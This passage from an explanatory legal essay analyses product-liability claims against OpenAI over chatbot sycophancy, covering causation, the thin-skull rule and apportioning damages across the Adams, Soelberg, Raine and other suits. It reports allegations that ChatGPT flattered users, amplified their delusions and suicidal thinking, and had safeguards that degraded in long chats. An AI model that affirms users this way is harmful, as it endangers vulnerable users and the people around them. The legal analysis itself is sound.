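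A warning to the user also does not protect the person he suspects. Soelberg's estate alleges that his mother and other relatives were unaware of the danger until it was too late, according to Hagens Berman's *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*. A warning is therefore a poor substitute for a safer design. Courts often take the same view of machinery and expect a manufacturer to guard the blade if it reasonably can, even if a sticker warns people to keep their fingers away.

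### Proving that the defect led to the injury

Causation would probably be the hardest thing for Neil to prove. Under the usual legal test, called "but-for" causation, he has to show that he probably would not have been hurt without the defect.

Juries in California usually decide whether the defect was a *substantial factor* in the harm, meaning a cause that was more than remote or trivial, but not necessarily the only one. This sounds less strict than the but-for test, but the standard instruction normally adds that something isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still applies. The main exception is for independent causes that were each enough, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

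If a chatbot introduces a suspicion, but-for causation is fairly easy to argue, because without the suspicion the man would have had no reason to drive to his brother's house. Causation is harder to argue when the chatbot amplifies a suspicion he already had. Martin suspected Neil before he opened the chatbot, so the company can argue that he might have lost his temper anyway. The substantial-factor test doesn't avoid this difficulty, since jurors still have to decide how much the chatbot added to Martin's existing suspicion.

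Neil must also show that the *defect* caused the injury, not just that the chatbot did. If a less agreeable version would also have backed Martin's suspicion, the excess agreement made no difference.

Plaintiffs who rely on statistics alone can lose even when the design is defective, as a change to the invented figures shows. If the redesign cuts severe harms from 3 to 1 per million, the design causes 200 of the 300 harms each year. A plaintiff about whom we know nothing else has a 67% chance of being one of the 200, which is more likely than not. Suppose instead that the redesign cuts harms only from 3 to 2 per million. It would still prevent $500 million worth of harm (100 injuries) at a cost of $300 million, so the design would still be defective. But each plaintiff would have only a 33% chance of being among the 100. If they all relied on the statistics, they would all lose, and the company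 would pay nothing for 100 severe injuries a year.

Prior beliefs make this outcome more likely, because users who would have acted anyway add to the harms that no redesign could prevent. But a jury usually has more than statistics. In an amplification case, the best evidence about an individual user is probably a moment when the user's belief was weakening or the chatbot added something new. In Soelberg's case, the effect of ChatGPT's replies about the vodka bottle and the printer would be easier to isolate than the effect of one more assurance that he was right.

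Martin's choice to throw the punch is also relevant here, and a court would mostly ask whether the company could have foreseen that kind of attack. In its answer to the family of Adam Raine, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Misuse is an awkward defence when the alleged defect is sycophancy, because telling a chatbot what you think and asking if you are right is a very ordinary way to use one.

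### The Adams and Soelberg suits

Both estates plead nearly everything described above. According to Courthouse News, they bring the same claims: strict liability and negligence for both defective design and failure to warn, unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a "survival" claim, which covers what the dead person could have sued for if they had lived.

Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT went well beyond agreeing with Soelberg. When he said his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, the chatbot allegedly described this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt, Courthouse News reported. If the chat log confirms this, a jury could find that ChatGPT gave him the motive to kill, since a man has more reason to attack someone he thinks is still trying to kill him than someone who tried to poison him in the past.

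Soelberg's estate alleges that neither death would have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT. It also says ChatGPT "created and expanded on a delusional world" that he was "more than ready to believe". His readiness helps the estate show that the danger was foreseeable. But OpenAI could also use it to dispute causation, by arguing that someone that ready to believe might have found support elsewhere.

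OpenAI has so far fought the federal suit mainly over where it should be heard. According to the filings listed in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, OpenAI asked the court on 11 March 2026 to dismiss the suit because it largely mirrored the Adams case in state court. The estate replied two weeks later that the cases were different, and on 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg agreed with the estate.

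Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle all of its issues. He did not rule on liability. Unlike Judge Conway in *Garcia*, he also did not consider whether the allegations by Soelberg's estate, if true, would amount to a valid claim. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the result as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to misread as a decision that the claim was valid.

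But his reasons are relevant to amplification. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The answer on failure to warn may also differ between the two deaths, because OpenAI may have known about one risk and not the other.

So one estate could win and the other lose. Earlier police reports describe suicide threats and attempts, which would help OpenAI argue that Soelberg might have killed himself anyway. The public record has less evidence that, before using ChatGPT, he already held the beliefs that seem to have put his mother in danger. But OpenAI would have a stronger foreseeability defense against her estate, because warnings about chatbots and suicide were more common than warnings about chatbots and murder. Neither suit appears to have produced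 a ruling on these points by December 2026.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the Adams suit with eleven others against OpenAI from across California (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request, while Adams's estate and the Raine family opposed it. Murphy's order also paused all twelve suits until the courts assigned a judge to run them. In March, OpenAI therefore asked the federal court to give way to a case that had recently been put on hold.

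By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and the families answer that their complaint is about design decisions.

The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blamed a combination of features, including sycophancy, a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and constant availability. They allege that ChatGPT mirrors distorted beliefs or fails to challenge them, and that it misses chances to step in when a user voices doubt about his own thinking, which is what happened in the vodka bottle incident.

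Coordination puts the questions the cases share before one judge, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action. Whether GPT-4o agreed too readily is much the same question for every user, and the answer depends on company records that the plaintiffs can now pursue together. Causation depends on each user's history, so a finding of defect wouldn't decide any single case. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes coordination as a familiar way to group disputes about a new technology and notes that it doesn't address the merits.

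Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family in a recent suit, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The suit alleges that ChatGPT introduced this belief rather than amplified it. If a jury accepts this, the company can't point to a belief he already had.

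Even in this case, it is not entirely clear whether the ideas came from him or the chatbot. Focal News reports that, according to the suit, the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the chatbot followed his existing interest in philosophy. But that argument would be much weaker than the same argument about Soelberg, because an interest in Stoicism is very different from a wish to die.

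### The attorneys general

State governments are taking a different approach. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida brought a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states will consider much the same claims.

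OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also list encouraging paranoia and delusions among the harms. But their case is mainly about deception. A state suing over deceptive business practices usually has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people, and doesn't have to prove what a particular user would have done without the chatbot. Whether a user already held the belief, the main issue in the Adams and Soelberg suits, therefore matters much less.

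But these suits may do little for people like Neil. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on common-law claims and the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices, and a victory might bring penalties or court orders without establishing that sycophancy injured any particular person. OpenAI's published account of its sycophantic update shows that the company knew about the danger, but it also makes it harder to say that the company hid it.

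### Europe's new rules

Neil would have some advantages if he lived in Europe. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a later update that substantially changes a model could bring it under the new ones.

The directive treats AI developers as manufacturers and software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or the company's servers, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would probably fail. The injured person needn't be the user. The directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user whose psychosis a chatbot made worse could claim without any physical injury. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely psychological harm. Martin's resentment of his brother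 wouldn't qualify under the directive or in American courts, because it isn't an illness.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles California's expectations test, but the word "entitled" lets a judge hold that people deserve better than the flattery they are used to. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the release of GPT-5 alone wouldn't make GPT-4o defective.

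The largest difference concerns proof. Neil would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps him in several ways:

- Once he has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests for sycophancy. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act's ban on manipulation might count as one, though courts have yet to say.
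- If he proves the defect and his injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must presume the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The presumptions may help less with amplification than they first appear to. The directive was written with complicated products in mind, and a court can order a company to explain its model. Neil's difficulty is that he has to show what Martin would have done with a less agreeable chatbot. No disclosure would reveal that, and a judge might not regard it as a technical difficulty at all. Sycophancy also probably doesn't typically lead to a broken jaw. A worsened delusion is a more likely result, so the presumptions could help deluded users more than the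 people they attack.

European law has a case similar to that of the mushroom encyclopedia. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's top court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise says that information isn't a product. A company could argue that "Neil is probably stealing from you" is also only information. As in the United States, Neil would do better to complain about how the software works.

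## Users who were already vulnerable, and how damages are divided

Under the thin-skull rule, a wrongdoer is liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. If a jury finds that a chatbot was defective and that its replies caused a user's breakdown, the company usually can't reduce the damages by arguing that the same replies wouldn't have harmed most people.

In 1891 Wisconsin's highest court applied the idea to a schoolboy who had kicked a classmate on the leg. The classmate had an earlier injury that the boy didn't know about, and lost the use of the leg. The court held the boy liable for all of the harm, although nobody could have predicted it.

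### Why the wrongdoer pays for a thin skull

Fragile people have as much right as anyone else to walk down a street or use a product. If they could recover only what a sturdy person would have lost, the law would cover a smaller share of their losses as those losses grew.

The rule also makes companies pay for the damage they actually do. Suppose a defect hurts 100 people. Ninety-nine lose $1,000 each and one fragile person loses $1 million, for a total of $1,099,000. If the company owed each of them only what a sturdy person would lose, it would pay $100,000, less than a tenth of the total, and would have too little reason to fix the defect. The company pays less when a victim is tough, so it has little ground to object to paying in full when a victim is fragile.

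Damages are meant to cover the victim's loss, however little the wrongdoer is to blame, so the rule looks harsh on the schoolboy, who deserved a reprimand rather than having to pay a ruinous sum. A company with hundreds of millions of users has less reason to complain, because it can be sure that some of them are fragile.

The thin-skull rule determines only how much a defendant owes. The claimant must first prove that the defendant is liable and caused the injury, and in a negligence claim some injury of that general kind must have been foreseeable. If a deluded user reads a chatbot's "Good morning" as a coded order to attack his neighbour, the company has done nothing wrong, so his fragility doesn't make it liable.

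Courts also expect injured people to take reasonable care afterwards. In 1969 the House of Lords ruled that an employer who had to pay for a man's injury at work did not also have to pay for the ankle he broke later. His leg sometimes gave way after the accident, and he had started down a steep staircase with no handrail.

### Making an existing condition worse

A different rule applies to someone who was already suffering. A defendant who made an existing condition worse pays only for the worsening, because damages shouldn't leave the victim better off than he would have been without the wrong. Canadian courts call this the crumbling-skull rule when the condition was going to deteriorate anyway.

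Both rules can apply to the same person. In 1962 an English judge considered the case of a factory worker who had burned his lip on a splash of molten metal. The tissue was already prone to cancer, and he died of cancer three years later. The judge held the employer liable for the death because a burn was foreseeable, even though cancer wasn't. But he reduced the damages substantially because the man might have developed cancer without the burn.

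The aggravation rule seems to fit the Californian with bipolar disorder who, according to Law360, says ChatGPT deepened his delusions. If he proves this, OpenAI would owe him for how much worse his condition became than it would have been without the chats, but not for the bipolar disorder itself.

The damages can depend heavily on the choice of rule. In a hypothetical case, a user's breakdown costs him $1 million in treatment, lost wages and suffering. The company's psychiatrist says that 40% of this harm would have happened anyway, and the jury finds the user 25% at fault for ignoring warnings.

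| | Aggravation rule | Thin-skull rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Harm that would have happened anyway | −$400,000 | No deduction |
| Harm the company answers for | $1,000,000 − $400,000 = $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| User's 25% share of fault | −$150,000 | −$250,000 |
| Award | $450,000 | $750,000 |

The thin-skull rule is not meant to cover harm that would have happened anyway, so if the jury accepts the psychiatrist's figure, the right award is $450,000. The user gets $750,000 if he persuades the jury that he was stable but easy to hurt, or if the court decides that nobody can separate the two parts of the harm. The lawyers would therefore argue mostly about his medical history.

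The company might also try to use his illness twice, first to argue that he would have broken down anyway and then as evidence that he was at fault. The second use is a mistake, because the 25% should reflect what he did, such as ignoring warnings he was able to act on, and not the fact that he was ill.

### Is a prior belief a thin skull?

Courts have extended the thin-skull rule to beliefs. In the English criminal case *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, who died after she refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds. The judges upheld his manslaughter conviction because attackers must take their victims as they find them, including their faith. In 1985 an Australian judge wrote that a defendant must take the plaintiff "with all his weaknesses, beliefs and reactions". That case concerned a boy who hit his head getting off a bus and developed a rare psychological illness.

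The woman's faith wasn't harming her before the attack, though it led her to refuse treatment afterwards. A chatbot user's belief may be just as harmless before he starts using the chatbot, or it may already be ruining his life. The right comparison therefore depends on how much the belief was harming him beforehand.

A man who has distrusted his relatives for 20 years, while holding down a job and sleeping well, has something like a thin skull. If a defective chatbot turns his distrust into a breakdown, the company should pay for the whole breakdown. A man who is already in hospital with delusions about his relatives has an existing injury, and the company should pay only for any worsening. If his delusions were growing and he would have lost his job in six months anyway, but the chatbot made him lose it now, the company should pay six months' wages.

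Damages should be divided according to the harm, not according to how much of the belief the user already held. Suppose the chatbot raised Martin's certainty that Neil was stealing from 10% to 99%, and the company offered to pay for everything except the share it attributed to the first 10 points. Martin's original suspicion hadn't hurt anybody. If he would never have acted on it, there was no existing injury to deduct, even though the suspicion was his own.

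Courts don't usually ask how a skull became thin, which weakens an objection a company could raise, that nobody chooses a thin skull but a belief is partly the believer's own work. For example, a surgeon who botches an operation on a drunk driver generally can't reduce the damages he owes because of the driver's part in the crash, even though the driver needed surgery only because of it. Someone who formed a foolish belief before he met the chatbot is in much the same position as the driver. But a court can take into account what he did once the conversations began as his share of the fault.

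None of this reduces Neil's claim, because the suspicion was Martin's and Neil did nothing careless. The court would divide responsibility between Martin and the company. In California, a victim can generally collect all of his financial losses from any one of several wrongdoers, but each wrongdoer owes only its own share of his pain and suffering. If Neil has $40,000 of medical bills and $100,000 of pain and suffering, and the company is 30% at fault, he can collect $70,000 from the company. He would have to get the other $70,000 from Martin, who may not have it.

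### Harm that can't be divided

Courts divide harm when there is a reasonable basis for doing so, such as medical records from before and after the person used the chatbot, and otherwise treat it as indivisible. Death is the clearest example of indivisible harm, because it can't be separated into a part caused by a chatbot and a part caused by an illness.

In *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), Canada's Supreme Court heard the case of a man with a history of back trouble who had two car accidents and later suffered a slipped disc while exercising. The trial judge thought the accidents had contributed 25% to the injury and awarded him a quarter of his losses. The Supreme Court awarded him the full amount because the accidents had helped to cause a single injury, and the judge hadn't found that it would have happened without them. In some American states, including Colorado, a defendant who worsens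 an existing condition likewise pays for all the harm if the jury can't separate the old from the new.

This favours users whose beliefs a chatbot amplified, because old and new suspicions are at least as hard to separate as two causes of a slipped disc. It is a little unfair to the company, which may pay for some harm it didn't cause. But if the company failed to take care, it seems fairer for the company to bear the uncertainty than for the injured person to bear it.

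Even when a death cannot be divided among its causes, the damages for it can vary. In a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and died of the shock. The court said that if he would have fallen to his death anyway, the company had deprived him of only a few moments of life, and the damages should reflect that. A defendant can therefore use a victim's earlier condition to argue that the victim had little time left, but would need good evidence.

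### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after using ChatGPT regularly for about seven months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they make the same seven claims as the Adams and Soelberg estates.

The complaint describes a teenager who first used ChatGPT for geometry homework and questions about becoming a doctor, and whose chats showed he was "eager to plan for his future". It alleges that ChatGPT validated his darkest thoughts once he began to share them, presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, and gave him practical help. The Raines also allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages mentioning self-harm rose tenfold.

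OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, citing his history and the more than 100 times it says ChatGPT told him to seek help. Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death* that, according to the company's filing, Adam told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The filing also says he told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him.

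The two descriptions of Adam don't necessarily conflict, since a teenager can have suicidal thoughts and still look up universities. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

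Even if OpenAI is right about the earlier thoughts, they don't reduce the damages by themselves. A boy who had survived years of such thoughts had something like a thin skull. To benefit from his history, OpenAI would have to persuade a jury either that he would probably have died at about the same time without ChatGPT or that his life would have been much shorter than average anyway. In the first case, his parents would normally recover nothing for his death. The alleged rise in messages between January and April would count against both arguments, though he might have written more because he was getting worse for other reasons. A 40% deduction like the one in the table would make little sense here, because there was only one death.

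### Shared fault and misuse

California reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault, and since 1978 it has done so in strict liability cases too. A user who was 60% at fault for a $1 million loss could recover $400,000 there. In many other states he would get nothing, because they bar claims by people who were mostly to blame. If the user has died, his share of the fault also reduces what his family can recover in California.

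OpenAI's misuse defence could defeat the claim completely. According to TechSpot, the company says Adam's use of ChatGPT was unauthorised, unforeseeable or otherwise improper. It points out that its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm and from relying on ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts.

In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it and the misuse should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI will struggle to meet that standard, because a company that forbids a use in its terms has obviously thought of it. The Raines allege that in May 2024 OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions for such conversations, replacing a flat refusal with an instruction to keep talking and let users feel heard. They also say the instructions told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm,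 and there is a decent argument for continuing to talk to someone in distress. But OpenAI can't easily call these conversations unforeseeable if it wrote instructions for them.

A user's misuse can reduce the damages even if it was foreseeable. OpenAI could argue that Adam was at fault for breaking its terms and for not getting help after more than 100 suggestions to do so. A jury would have to compare him with a reasonably careful 16-year-old rather than an adult, and someone who is suicidal may be unable to act on good advice. The suggestions are better evidence that OpenAI took some care than that Adam was careless.

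The value of hotline referrals as evidence of care also depends on what ChatGPT wrote between them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports that, after the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards can "degrade" over long exchanges, so a chatbot that first suggests a hotline might eventually give a harmful answer. People in crisis are especially likely to have long exchanges.

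A 1999 English case shows a possible middle course. A prisoner of sound mind had killed himself in a police cell, and the police accepted that they had failed in their duty to guard against this. The House of Lords held them liable, because it would make no sense to impose a duty to prevent an act and then excuse the police when the act happened. But the Lords halved the damages because the prisoner shared responsibility for his death. American courts often make no deduction when a hospital carelessly fails to protect a suicidal patient. OpenAI never had custody of Adam, so his parents would have to explain why it owed him a comparable duty.

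The case is still at an early stage. It is one of the suits coordinated before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in August 2026 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers had told him to expect 50 or more suits (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026), and the litigation could last for years. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether Adam's history or his alleged misuse should reduce what OpenAI owes.

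### Does vulnerability strengthen the duty?

The thin-skull rule concerns what a company owes after it has hurt someone. The political philosopher Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) supports a stronger claim, that a company should take more care to avoid harm if its users are vulnerable. Goodin argues that we have special responsibilities to our children, friends and clients because their interests depend heavily on what we do, not mainly because we agreed to look after them. In his view, the more our choices can affect someone, the stronger our responsibility to protect them.

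On this view, whether someone is vulnerable to a company depends on their relationship to it, not on a diagnosis. A healthy but lonely man who talks to ChatGPT for six hours a day is vulnerable to OpenAI in a way that a woman with schizophrenia who never uses a chatbot is not. Neil is vulnerable too, because his safety depends partly on how readily the company's chatbot agrees with Martin.

Goodin's principle spreads responsibility widely. A suicidal teenager is vulnerable to a chatbot company and also to his family, school and doctors, who can often help him more. But Goodin can accept that responsibility is shared, and the company still has the most control over its chatbot's replies.

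Courts sometimes reason in a similar way in negligence cases. In 1964 the House of Lords heard the case of a blind man who had fallen over a long-handled hammer that an electricity board's workmen had laid across a London pavement to keep people away from their trench. The hammer was an adequate warning for people who could see it. The Lords held that the board should have allowed for blind pedestrians, who made up about one in 500 Londoners. By OpenAI's estimate, about one in 1,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a smaller share but far more people than will ever walk past one trench.

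The main worry about a stronger duty or full liability is that companies may shut vulnerable people out. Suppose a company earns $100 a year from a vulnerable user who gets $1,000 worth of help from its chatbot. He also has a one in 10,000 chance of suffering $5 million of harm because of it, so the company's expected liability is $500. Serving him does more good than harm, but the company expects to lose $400 a year on him and would rather ban him.

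EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* already urges companies to restrict users by age and end sessions automatically at the first sign of emotional distress. Ending sessions this way would cut off a widow who mentions she has been crying, and it would teach people in real trouble to hide it.

If a safer design could prevent 90% of the harm for $30 per user, the company's expected liability would fall to $50 and it would make $20 a year from the same man. It would then have a reason to keep him and fix the chatbot. Full liability encourages companies to exclude fragile users mainly when safety is expensive or when companies can identify those users cheaply, which they are currently bad at doing.

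The electricity board only had to put up a better barrier, which would have protected everyone, so it didn't need to find out which pedestrians were blind either. Similarly, making a chatbot less sycophantic for all its users would help Neil as well as Martin.

If liability did start to drive useful chatbots away from the people who rely on them, governments could compensate injuries another way. In the 1980s, lawsuits were driving American vaccine makers out of the market, so Congress set up a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A fund for chatbot injuries would be harder to run. Doctors can list the conditions a vaccine is known to cause and how soon they appear, but no such list exists for the effects of a chatbot agreeing with someone for weeks.
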